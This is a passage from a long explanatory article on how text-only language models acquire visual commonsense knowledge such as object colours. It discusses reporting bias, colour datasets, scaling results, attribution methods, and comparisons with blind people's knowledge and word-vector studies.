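# Where a language model's knowledge of how things look comes from, and how far interpretability can explain it

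## What visual commonsense knowledge is and what explaining its origin would require

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text, its corpus, to predict which word comes next. A text-only model is trained without images, yet a current one will almost always answer "yellow" when asked what colour a banana is. It must have learned this from text, since no developer programmed the fact in, but how it did so is unsettled. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, offers several methods for investigating this process, each of which can explain only part of it.

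The banana's colour is a piece of visual commonsense knowledge, which is knowledge of how everyday things typically look. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) built a test of it that covers more than 5,000 subjects and five kinds of property: colour, shape, material, size, and what appears together in a scene (a fence and a horse, for example). Absolute sizes are hard to find, so they tested size by comparison. They sorted nouns into five classes from tiny to huge, with pill, book, table, lion and mountain as typical members, and paired nouns from different classes to get facts such as that a lion is larger than a book.

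Visual commonsense knowledge concerns how things look in general. The canonical colour of a banana, meaning the colour it typically has, is yellow, even though a system asked about a photograph of an unripe banana should answer "green". Tests of visual commonsense knowledge use text-only questions, whereas benchmarks for visual question answering always supply a picture with the question. *What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?* (Hagström and Johansson, 2022) points out that supplying a picture hinders a fair comparison with models that cannot take pictures.

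Hagström and Johansson's own definition goes further, describing the knowledge as commonsense to humans "and thus not attainable from text alone due to reporting bias". Reporting bias is people's tendency to leave the obvious unsaid, so that text misstates how common things are. For example, writers have more reason to mention that a banana is green than that it is yellow. Researchers dispute whether this puts the knowledge out of reach of text, so it should not be part of the definition. The definition also fits poorly with the same paper's finding that a text-only model trained on image captions and questions about images did about as well as a multimodal model, one trained on both text and images.

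### What a model learns in pretraining

Pretraining is the long initial phase in which a model works through its corpus. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. To reduce this penalty, it slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that make up the network. Older models such as BERT and RoBERTa learn in a similar way to fill in words hidden in a sentence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

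This procedure does not mark which statements are facts. The model links "banana" to "yellow" only to the extent that the link helps it predict words. The finished parameters don't record which sentences changed them, so nobody can look up the source of a fact in the model.

The model represents each token internally as a vector, a list of typically several hundred to several thousand numbers. A series of layers updates these vectors, each mixing in information from the surrounding tokens. When the model processes "The colour of a banana is", the last token's vector must end up containing whatever makes "yellow" a more likely next word than "purple". Researchers can record these vectors and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as colour from the numbers.

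### How researchers measure it

The simplest test compares the probabilities a model assigns to different words, without examining its vectors. A cloze prompt is a sentence with a gap, such as "Most bananas are …". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) gave such prompts to text-only models and limited the answers to the eleven basic colour terms of English. For a model that fills gaps, they took the probabilities of the eleven words and rescaled them to sum to one. For a model that predicts each word only from the words before it, they completed the sentence with each colour and compared the probabilities of the finished sentences.

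To get something to compare the models with, the researchers asked crowd workers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of the eleven colours. They turned the ratings into an average distribution for each object, rejecting any batch in which spinach was not more than half green. Even an object with one obvious colour has a spread, and lemons came out 73 percent yellow. Bananas are green before they turn yellow and brown afterwards, so a model that has learned what bananas look like should rank those colours above blue.

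Rank correlation scores this. It compares the order in which people and the model place the colours and ignores the exact percentages, which, as Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues note, may shift with the data. The usual version is Spearman's coefficient. If no colours tie, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of colour $i$ and $n$ is the number of colours. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Kendall's coefficient, which Paik and colleagues also report, takes every pair of colours and subtracts the share that the two lists order differently from the share that they order alike.

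A model can score highly and still get an object's most typical colour wrong. Suppose it ranks all eleven colours for a banana as people do, except that it puts green first and yellow second. Two of the rank differences are then 1 and the rest are 0, so $\rho = 1 - 12/1320$, or about 0.99. This is one reason to report top-1 accuracy as well, the share of objects for which the model's top-ranked colour matches people's.

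The results of cloze prompts depend on their wording. Hagström and Johansson used 13 templates for colours and 8 for a wider set of visual properties. They found that scores varied greatly between templates and concluded that it is doubtful what a cloze task really measures. Paik and colleagues kept each model's best template for each object, which favours the models. The human answers used for comparison are also open to question. When asked for the most likely colours of a "mouse", people think of the animal and answer white and grey, but the most common colour in labelled photographs is black, because most of the mice in them are computer mice. A wrong answer to one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and a right answer shows that the model ranks that word above the alternatives in that sentence but doesn't explain why.

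### Four meanings of "where it comes from"

People who ask where the model's "yellow" comes from may want to know which layers or units of the network store the link between the fruit and the colour, when in training the model began to prefer "yellow", which passages in the corpus moved the parameters toward that answer, or what kind of inference took the model from text to fact. The corpus may contain direct evidence, which states the fact, such as "bananas are yellow". It may also contain indirect evidence, which doesn't state the fact but lets a reader infer it, such as a recipe that tells the cook to wait until the last green has gone from the peel, or a paint catalogue that lists "banana" between "lemon" and "custard".

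Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. If we learned that the fact is located in the middle layers, we would know nothing more about the corpus. If we had a list of the hundred most influential passages, we would still have to work out whether the model had copied a statement or inferred the colour from hints, because the list might well contain both. The available methods also differ in which of these questions they address.

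| Method | What it can establish about "yellow" | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether the colour is readable from the internal vectors, and at which layer | Whether the model uses it, and which text put it there |
| Component attribution | Which parts of the network or the prompt the answer depends on | When the dependence arose, and from what text |
| Comparison of checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training) | Between which two copies the answer became right | Which of the many passages in between mattered |
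| Training-data attribution | Which training examples probably pushed the answer most | Whether the model copied or inferred |
| Retraining experiment (training again on deliberately altered text) | Whether a given kind of text makes a difference | Where in the network the fact sits |

Only retraining bears at all directly on the kind of inference, because an experimenter can remove the direct evidence from the training data and see whether the model still gives the same answer. It is also the most expensive of the five.

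### Two kinds of attribution

Component attribution and training-data attribution share a noun, and papers often shorten both to "attribution". Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, set the definitions side by side. They separate out a further type, feature attribution, which scores parts of the input; since it too looks only at a finished model, it can go together with component attribution here. Their main point is that the types rely on the same techniques (perturbation, gradients, linear approximation) and differ in what they score. The simplest version of each makes both the likeness and the difference plain. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the probability of "yellow" for the prompt $x$ under parameters $\theta$. Then

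$$\gamma_k = f_\theta(x) - f_\theta^{(-k)}(x) \qquad\qquad \psi_j = f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_{-j}}(x)$$

The score $\gamma_k$ measures how far the probability of "yellow" falls when we switch off component $k$ of the network and run the same model again, which takes seconds. The score $\psi_j$ compares the original model with one trained again without training example $j$, whose parameters are $\theta_{-j}$. No one can retrain a large model once for every document in its corpus, so practical methods of training-data attribution, such as influence functions, estimate $\psi_j$ without retraining.

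The two formulas look so alike that they are easy to confuse. A finding that a certain group of units produces "yellow" identifies where the knowledge is located in the model, but it can be mistaken for an explanation of where the knowledge came from.

"Attribution" can also mean finding a source that supports an output, as a chatbot does when it adds a link. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this corroborative attribution and distinguishes it from contributive attribution, which looks for the training data that produced the output. A botany page can corroborate what a model says about the colour of bananas even if the page was never in the training corpus.

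### Why the training text has to be open

Answering questions about the date and the source requires material that most developers don't release. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) lists what a causal study of training text needs: checkpoints, the state of the training algorithm at each checkpoint, and the batches of text in training order. With these, a researcher can go back to a checkpoint, change the text that came next, repeat that stretch of training and compare the two outcomes. The paper counts a property of the text as a cause of a behaviour if changing the property measurably changes the behaviour. The property need not be the only cause, and the behaviour need not disappear.

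Models that anyone can download often fall short of this, because an open-weight model comes with its final parameters and little else. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) does not count a search agent as fully open, even though its makers published the agent's own training pipeline, because the base model's pretraining data is not fully available. That strictness is right for the banana example, since a model most likely learns a colour fact of this sort in pretraining.

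Much of the research has therefore used Pythia, a suite of models from 2023, and OLMo, a series from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) took about twenty checkpoints from each of several OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 models, within the first trillion tokens of training, to see in what order abilities emerge. Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, asked which parts of Olmo 3's corpus support social reasoning. Scores for single documents were too noisy to show this, so Riedl pooled them into 576 combinations of topic and format. It may also be hard to trace a model's knowledge of how bananas look to a single page.

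More such models became available in 2026. Olmo 3, whose pretraining corpus Dolma 3 has about 6 trillion tokens, is still a standard choice, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another fully open language model with checkpoints from every major training stage. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released six models in September, the largest with 375 billion parameters, together with training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November, presents five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, as a successor to Pythia's approach. Pythia needed a successor because its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam.

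A drawback of newer corpora is that they can include text generated by models trained on images, so a text-only model may pick up some of what another model learned from pictures. After pretraining, Olmo 3 is trained on a further 100 billion tokens of selected text. By Ettinger and colleagues' breakdown, more than half of that text is synthetic, including reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, which was trained on images. How much this contributes to colour knowledge is unclear, but it is probably little. Pythia's older corpus is less affected, as are Olmo 3's checkpoints from before the extra stage, though recent web text also contains machine writing.

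The problem is much greater with today's leading models, because they take images as well as text and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data. Open models are also becoming multimodal. Apertus 1.0, released by a Swiss project in September 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Apertus 1.5* how they continued its training on text, images and audio, converting each image into tokens so that the same prediction task applies to all three. If the newer model answers "yellow", either text or images could be responsible. Training on images can also affect answers to questions that contain none. *Language Is Not All You Need* (2023) reports that a multimodal model beat a text-only one on the colours and sizes of objects when both received only text, and attributes this to a transfer of visual knowledge. Comparing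 the two Apertus versions would not isolate the effect of images, because the newer one was also trained on more text.

### Three views

On one view, a language model says bananas are yellow because it repeats a statement that appears often enough in its corpus. On another, the model infers appearance from indirect evidence, so it could answer "yellow" even if no sentence in the corpus gave the colour of a banana. *Visually-Augmented Language Modeling* (2022) states a third view, that text so rarely describes the properties of objects that language models probably lack this knowledge, and that images have to supply it.

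## The view that models repeat what text says about objects

The case for this view starts from what pretraining optimises. A model lowers its penalty by matching its corpus, and how the world looks doesn't enter the calculation. Suppose that after a certain phrase about bananas, the next word in the corpus is "green" 80 percent of the time and "yellow" the rest of the time. If the model gives "green" a probability of $p$, its average penalty at that point is

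$$L(p) = -0.8\ln p - 0.2\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at exactly $p = 0.8$. A model that had learned this corpus perfectly would give "green" an 80 percent chance even if every banana on earth were yellow.

On this view, a model's knowledge of how an object looks is the distribution of words that people have written about it. A model correctly answers "yellow" because enough writers have used that word with the object's name. To test this, researchers need objects whose written descriptions don't match how they look, since a model that copies text should copy its mistakes too.

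### Why writers leave out the obvious

Reporting bias makes such disagreements common. The philosopher Paul Grice identified one cause in 1975 with his maxim of quantity, which holds that people give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they leave out what the listener already knows or can work out. Someone handing over an ordinary yellow pencil will probably just call it "a pencil", but may well mention the color of a blue one.

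Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured the effect in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, while "was late" occurs fifteen times as often as "was on time". They also examined the output of Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims. Almost a million of the claims it had extracted were that a person may have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 were that a person may have a spleen.

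Grice's maxim explains only part of this. Gordon and Van Durme add that people write about what matters to them even when it is unsurprising, and that the distortion varies by genre. For example, writers mention brown hair even though it is common. In the web text, "brown hair" appears 594,997 times and "red hair" 382,989 times. These counts put the two colors in the right order but greatly overstate how common red hair is, whereas for bananas in books even the order is wrong. So we can't tell from the existence of reporting bias alone how badly a copying model would do on a particular object.

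A model trained on text does not necessarily inherit the distortion in these counts. Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested whether BERT, RoBERTa and OpenAI's GPT-2 do in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* For actions such as blinking, eating and dying, they compared how often people really do them with how often text mentions them and how strongly the models predict them. They measured the differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and larger for more different ones. The divergence from real frequencies was 2.94 for word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models exaggerated some rare events even more than the text did. BERT, whose corpus included Wikipedia, overestimated dying, possibly because so many Wikipedia articles are about dead people. RoBERTa, which learned from web pages, overestimated murders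 and arrests.

Shwartz and Choi's colour experiment supports the copying view more directly. They collected about 1.2 million Wikipedia sentences in which a colour word modifies a noun, hid the colour word, and trained BERT and RoBERTa further to predict it. Before this training, neither model's large version had green among its top three choices for "The … banana is tasty". Afterwards both ranked green first, and green is also the most common colour for "banana" in those sentences. Accuracy on held-out sentences rose from around 55 percent to around 70 percent, but Shwartz and Choi warn that this test is drawn from text and shares its bias towards the unusual.

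The result is weaker than it looks because the gap comes right before "banana", where writers put "green" to say that a banana is unripe. A model could learn that habit perfectly and still complete "Most bananas are …" with "yellow", because the penalty formula applies to each context separately.

### The CoDa dataset

Paik and colleagues avoided the circularity by using the crowd ratings described in the previous section as the ground truth. These ratings make up their Color Dataset (CoDa). The researchers chose its objects from the labels of Open Images, a large collection of photographs, and dropped any that occur fewer than 25 times in Wikipedia, such as "dog bed", which occurs 19 times. They also removed labels for people, broad categories such as "food", and transparent things such as windows, which left 521 objects. All the raters lived in the United States, so the ratings reflect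 how objects look there. Carrots, for example, vary less in colour in the United States than in some Asian countries.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the objects by how concentrated their ratings were, regardless of which colours the workers had chosen. This gave 198 single-colour objects, such as carrots and spinach; 208 multi-colour objects with two to four typical colours, such as apples; and 115 any-colour objects, such as shirts and cars. The researchers expected reporting bias to be worst for the single-colour group, because readers will assume the colour of a carrot without being told.

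To find out what text says, they counted two- and three-word sequences (n-grams) in which a colour word comes before the object's name. If $\phi(c,o)$ is the count for colour $c$ and object $o$, and $C$ is the set of eleven colours, the probability of a colour $c^*$ according to the text is

$$P(c^*\mid o) = \frac{\phi(c^*,o)}{\sum_{c\in C}\phi(c,o)}$$

In the Google Books corpus, "green banana" is 4.32 times as frequent as "yellow banana". If these were the only colours writers used for bananas, $P(\text{green}\mid\text{banana})$ would be 4.32/5.32, or about 0.81.

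In the same counts, writers in Google Books name a colour in 5.6 of every 100 mentions of single-colour objects, 9.7 for multi-colour objects and 20.3 for any-colour objects. Wikipedia has the same order at lower rates (1.5, 1.9 and 3.0). This is the most convincing result in the paper, but it is only about how people write.

Paik and colleagues compared three families of text-only models with the word counts. The table shows results for the best version of each family, in the order single-, multi- and any-colour objects. Correlations are Spearman's $\rho$ with people's ratings, multiplied by 100.

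| | Correlation with people | Top colour right (%) | $\Delta\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | 41.7 / 47.1 / 43.5 | 43.9 / 30.3 / 33.9 | – |
| GPT-2 | 40.3 / 44.8 / 48.1 | 40.4 / 29.8 / 40.0 | −0.55 / −1.49 / 5.29 |
| RoBERTa | 47.8 / 50.2 / 52.5 | 42.9 / 33.2 / 36.5 | 7.17 / 4.57 / 9.97 |
| ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) | 43.7 / 44.6 / 48.2 | 34.3 / 26.9 / 35.7 | 2.69 / −1.53 / 5.07 |

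For single-colour objects, none of the models identified the top colour correctly more often than simple word counting did. The models' answers also matched the word counts more closely than they matched people's judgments. The paper reports an average of Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients of about 63 with the word counts in every group, against 40 to 43 with the human ratings. It concludes from this that reporting bias inherently limits text-only training.

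The last column of the table fits that conclusion less well. $\Delta\rho$ measures how much more closely the model's ranking of the colours agrees with people's ranking than the word-count ranking does. A model that reproduced the counts exactly would score zero. The paper says a model amplifies reporting bias if the value is negative and mitigates it if the value is positive. Six of the nine values are positive, and RoBERTa scores 7.17 on single-colour objects, the group that reporting bias should affect most.

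The paper says that models amplify the bias for single-colour objects by about 5 points on average, but that average covers all fourteen text-only models, including some very weak ones. The smallest version of ALBERT's second release has a $\Delta\rho$ of −19.54. Such a low score need not mean amplification, since a model that has learned very little about carrots will also agree with people less than the counts do. GPT-2's scores suggest that poor knowledge of colours is at least part of the explanation. On the Kendall version of the measure, its scores for single-colour objects rise from −6.60 for the smallest size to −1.01 for the largest.

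The positive values are also somewhat suspect, because they rely on each model's best template for each object, an advantage the word counts did not have. With one fixed prompt for every object, RoBERTa's overall accuracy drops from 37.6 percent to 7.3 percent, below the 9.1 percent expected from random guessing among eleven colours.

### Do larger models still follow the text?

That last figure comes from *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022), which repeated the CoDa test on much larger models. The earlier results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the large RoBERTa 335 million, and ViComTe, a wider test of visual properties by Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, covered models of similar size. Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's T5 and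 PaLM, the largest with 540 billion parameters. They used the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color …", changing only the object. The models saw the prompt either alone or after examples with the right answers filled in. These are the results for GPT-3 and PaLM with five examples, with correlations again multiplied by 100.

| | Top colour right, all objects (%) | Top colour right, single-colour (%) | Correlation with people | Correlation with word counts |
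|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | 36.3 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 100 |
| GPT-3, 350 million | 20.5 | 19.7 | 25.4 | 42.2 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 28.8 | 32.3 | 37.1 | 51.9 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 42.4 | 53.5 | 47.1 | 57.1 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 63.1 | 82.3 | 62.3 | 55.9 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 43.8 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 62.0 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 58.2 | 73.2 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 64.9 | 80.8 | 66.2 | 60.1 |

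As models grow, their answers get closer to the word counts, but only up to a certain size. Their agreement with people keeps rising beyond it. The two largest models are right about more than 80 percent of single-colour objects, compared with 44 percent for predictions from the word counts. Of ten PaLM errors that the researchers inspected, nine were defensible, such as calling mangoes yellow where the ratings favoured orange. The one clear mistake was calling a picnic basket red.

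The PaLM rows are better evidence about the effect of model size than the GPT-3 rows. OpenAI didn't disclose the sizes of its models, so the GPT-3 sizes in the table are outside estimates. The largest GPT-3 also had training data up to June 2021, while the data for the smaller ones stopped at October 2019. The largest GPT-3 can't have memorised the answers, because CoDa came out in October 2021. This is less certain for PaLM. A model trained today may well have CoDa in its training data, which would make a simple repeat of the test hard to interpret.

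Without examples, the largest GPT-3 correlates more strongly with the word counts (65.0) than with people (52.8), as does the largest PaLM (66.3 and 44.0). Some of the figures for people differ between the paper's tables, but this doesn't change which correlation is higher. Agreement with the counts also rises with every increase in model size in both families. So the paper's claim that the largest models start to overcome reporting bias holds when they see examples first, but much less clearly when they don't.

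I think the most natural reading is that the large models had learned both the usual colours and the way people write about colours.

PaLM's accuracy on single-colour objects rose from 53 to 81 percent when the prompt included five examples about other objects. Those examples can't teach a model that carrots are orange, so the improvement must draw on something already in its parameters. The examples show which kind of answer to give. Wording has a similar effect. Without examples, the largest GPT-3's accuracy fell from 55.5 to 27.3 percent when the researchers replaced "most" in the prompt with "some", and to 14.0 percent when they replaced it with "no". Counts of adjacent words can't explain these drops, because the counts are the same whichever word opens the sentence.

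Work on newer models addresses the question less directly. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) assembles 1,146 nouns, each with a primary and a secondary colour, and asks models to choose between the two. Because models tend to favour the first option, it counts a noun as having a firm default colour if a model picks the primary colour even when the other option comes first. The procedure doesn't compare these default colours with word counts, so it can't establish whether they follow the text or the world. *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (2024) covers GPT-4, which can take images as input, so the model's knowledge of colour need not come from text.

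Success on colour doesn't carry over to everything that writers leave unsaid. *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (2023) found that OPT-175B, a text-only model about as large as the largest GPT-3, scored 85 percent on what objects are made of but did no better than guessing on their mass. Captions also have reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues that this bias leaves models trained on images and captions weak at some basic kinds of reasoning, and that more data or larger models don't help, though it acknowledges that the trend could break at much larger scales.

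### What agreement with word counts can establish

The retest rules out a narrow version of the copying view, in which a model's answer simply reflects how often each colour word appears next to the object's name. It does not rule out a broader version, in which a large model repeats sentences that state the usual colour outright. Such sentences may appear in the corpus in picture books, language courses or encyclopedias. Reporting bias makes them rare compared with "green banana", but a statement that occurred once in every billion tokens would still occur about 5,900 times in the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining.

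Liu and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may be better at memorising longer passages that describe an object's typical colour without putting the two words side by side. In that case, what looks like generalisation would be memory of a context similar to the prompt. The word counts also come from Google Books and Wikipedia, which stand in for the models' real training data. If that data stated the obvious more often than books do, a model that only copied text would seem to have overcome a bias that was weaker in its own training data. The researchers doubt that this could account for scores of 80 percent, but they could not check.

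Agreement between a model and word counts is also weaker evidence for copying than it first appears, because the two can have a common cause. Real bananas influence what people write about them, from the phrase "green banana" to recipes that explain when the fruit is ready. A model could therefore learn a banana's colours from the recipes and still agree with the counts.

Partial correlation gives a rough idea of how much this common cause could explain. It estimates how strongly the model $m$ and the text $t$ would still agree if we held people's judgments $h$ constant:

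$$r_{mt\cdot h} = \frac{r_{mt} - r_{mh}\,r_{th}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{mh}^2)(1-r_{th}^2)}}$$

For the largest PaLM with five examples, the published averages are $r_{mt} = 0.601$, $r_{mh} = 0.662$ and $r_{th} = 0.442$, which gives about 0.46. For the smallest PaLM, the result is about 0.51. These figures are crude because the inputs are averages over objects and the human ratings contain errors. But they suggest that real colours explain only part of the agreement between model and text, and that even a model with 540 billion parameters reproduces some of the ways text departs from real colours.

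Those habits need not concern the particular object. "White" and "black" are more common words than "pink", so a model that slightly favours common colour words will agree somewhat with the counts for almost any object. We could check this by comparing the model's ranking for carrots with the word counts for an unrelated object, such as umbrellas. If the agreement were nearly as high as with the counts for carrots, most of it would come from the general frequency of colour words, and it would be little evidence of how the model learned that carrots are orange.

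### What the view predicts

If models repeat what text says, a model's answer "yellow" comes from a set of sentences that someone with access to the corpus could find by searching. Retraining the model without those sentences should remove the knowledge, and removal experiments test this. Retraining it with "yellow" changed to "blue" in all of those sentences should make it answer "blue". The view also predicts that a model will do no better than chance on objects whose colour nobody states, and that its accuracy on other objects will rise with the number of sentences that state their colour.

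These predictions can be tested only if researchers decide in advance what counts as a statement. "Bananas are yellow" clearly counts, and so does "she peeled the yellow banana", though it describes a single fruit. Indirect evidence, such as the recipe that mentions the green peel, does not. Without this limit, a defender of the view could answer every failed removal by pointing to another passage that hinted at the colour. All of a text-only model's knowledge comes directly or indirectly from its corpus, so a version that counted every hint as a statement could never be wrong, and would no longer differ from the view that models infer how things look.

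## The view that models infer appearance from indirect evidence in text

Someone who has never seen an ostrich can work out that it has feathers if they know it is a bird. On the inference view, a language model can do much the same. It learns from its training text what kind of thing an object is, what it is made of and what it is used for, and infers the object's appearance from these facts. Reporting bias would then matter less, because writers who never mention that passata is red still mention that it is made from tomatoes.

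People blind from birth offer a human comparison, although unlike a text-only model they can touch and hear things. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) points out that colour has no counterpart in touch or sound, so blind people must learn about it largely from language. The philosopher John Locke doubted that they could understand it at all. He thought a blind person who had learned that marigolds are yellow might use the word "yellow" correctly while believing that it referred to the flower's texture.

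### What blind adults know about animals

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested two explanations of how blind people learn what things look like. They might remember what sighted people tell them, such as that elephants are grey, or they might learn what kind of animal an elephant is and infer its appearance from that. If they rely on descriptions, they should disagree with sighted people most about features that are hard to describe, whereas if they rely on inference, they should disagree most about features that can't be inferred from the kind of animal.

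Twenty adults blind from birth and twenty sighted adults received cards with animal names in Braille or print. They ordered some animals by size and height, and sorted thirty into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put the two in the same pile, and correlated the results. They also scored how easily sighted people could describe their piles, with an index that is higher when people use few words and choose the same ones.

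| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between blind and sighted groups | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Ease of description (sighted group) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Correlation with evolutionary relatedness, sighted group | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with evolutionary relatedness, blind group | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Colour was the easiest feature to describe, yet the two groups agreed about it least. Kim and colleagues took this as evidence against learning from descriptions. The last two rows fit the inference explanation, since closely related animals tend to share a shape and a skin texture but not a colour. A simple formula shows why this matters. If someone knows nothing about an animal $a$ except which kind $k$ it belongs to, the probability they should give to a feature $f$ is

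$$P(f\mid a)=\sum_k P(f\mid k)\,P(k\mid a)$$

Four of the thirty animals were birds: a pigeon, a crow, a swan and a flamingo. Someone who knew only that they were birds could correctly say that all four have feathers. But the birds are grey, black, white and pink, so if that person guessed one colour for all four, they would be right about one at most.

Inferring from an animal's kind also gives only a rough idea of its size. Fifteen of the twenty blind participants and nineteen of the sighted ones judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears as larger than cows.

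A serious weakness of the argument from colour is its assumption that people mention what is easy to mention. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, tested this assumption in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour that speakers mentioned most often was not the typical one ("white elephant", for example). When speakers mentioned an animal's colour, they gave the typical one only a quarter of the time. Someone who learned entirely from descriptions would therefore also do badly on colour, so the low correlation is consistent with both explanations.

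The blind participants' mistakes are better evidence. When asked whether various animals have skin, scales, feathers or fur, 30 percent of them chose fur for elephants, 45 percent for rhinos and 50 percent for hippos. Over 95 percent of the sighted participants chose skin for all three. Few people are likely to describe hippos as furry, so the blind participants who chose fur were probably applying a rule about land mammals to an exception. In another task, participants chose which of three animals, a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, differed most in shape from the other two. Most sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 percent of the blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

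Ostarek and colleagues also object that the inference explanation is circular, because blind people must have learned from language what kind of animal a hippo is. This is a fair point about people, but it hardly weakens the inference view of language models, since a sentence that calls a hippo a mammal is only indirect evidence about its skin.

Animals may also be an unusually hard case. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind and sighted people share much of their knowledge of things and differ most on animals. Blind people seem to do better on fruit, though not consistently. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants in an earlier study could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them. Only half of the blind participants in another study,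 cited by Hauptman and colleagues, said that bananas are yellow. Bananas are a harder case for the inference view than a hippo's skin, because it is hard to guess a banana's colour from knowing that it is a fruit.

### Whether word statistics are enough

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) argued in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, a reply to Kim and colleagues, that explicit reasoning may be unnecessary. They used word vectors from programs that are older and simpler than language models. Such a program gives each word a single vector and adjusts it to predict nearby words, so words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. These vectors can capture appearance if people tend to use the names of similar-looking things in similar contexts, as Griffin, Wahab and Newell (2013) had proposed in *Distributional Learning of Appearance*.

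Lewis and colleagues measured, for instance, whether the vector for "shark" was closer to "skin" or to "feathers". This method classified animals by skin texture well above chance, and similarities between the animals' vectors correlated with how both groups had sorted them by shape, texture and colour. The correlation was again much weaker for colour than for shape. The vectors also reflected how closely animals are related, so patterns of word use contain even the knowledge of kinds that an inference about appearance would need.

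In *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied that blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than either group did with the word vectors. The vectors did reasonably well on shape but poorly on texture, and they led to mistakes that people never make, such as giving goldfish feathers. Someone who hears that "florbs" are a type of bird can infer that florbs have wings and feathers without ever reading a sentence that says so. Kim and colleagues suggested that language models would also learn appearance better if they made such inferences.

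The goldfish mistake is weak evidence about current language models, because a fixed word vector, unlike the vectors in a language model, can't take account of the rest of a sentence. The simpler programs' successes are more relevant, because anything they can extract from text is also there for a larger model to learn.

### Removing the sentences that make the link

*How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, by van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), went further and changed the text from which the vectors came. The study concerns associations between colours and adjectives, for instance that red is hot and blue is cold. To measure how hot or cold a colour is according to the vectors, the researchers subtracted the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" and compared the result with the colour's vector:

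$$s(\text{blue})=\cos\left(\vec v_{\text{hot}}-\vec v_{\text{cold}},\ \vec v_{\text{blue}}\right)$$

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so a low score places blue towards the cold end. The researchers calculated these scores for nine colours on seventeen scales and compared them with ratings from twelve blind and twenty sighted people. With vectors trained on fiction, a rise of one standard deviation in the score predicted a rise of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. These vectors predicted the ratings better than vectors trained on a much larger collection of web text, perhaps because fiction contains more expressions such as "green with envy".

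The researchers then deleted every sentence that contained both a colour word and one of the adjectives, and trained the vectors again. This made no measurable difference. Next they asked a hundred students to name things that fit both a colour and an adjective, such as something red and fast. After the researchers deleted every sentence containing any of the 242 answers that at least two students gave, the vectors predicted people's ratings much less well.

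A chain of associations would explain how a model infers appearance from indirect evidence. If "yellow" often appears with "banana", and "banana" with "ripe", the model can connect yellow with ripeness even if no sentence mentions both. Deleting the sentences about bananas would break this chain.

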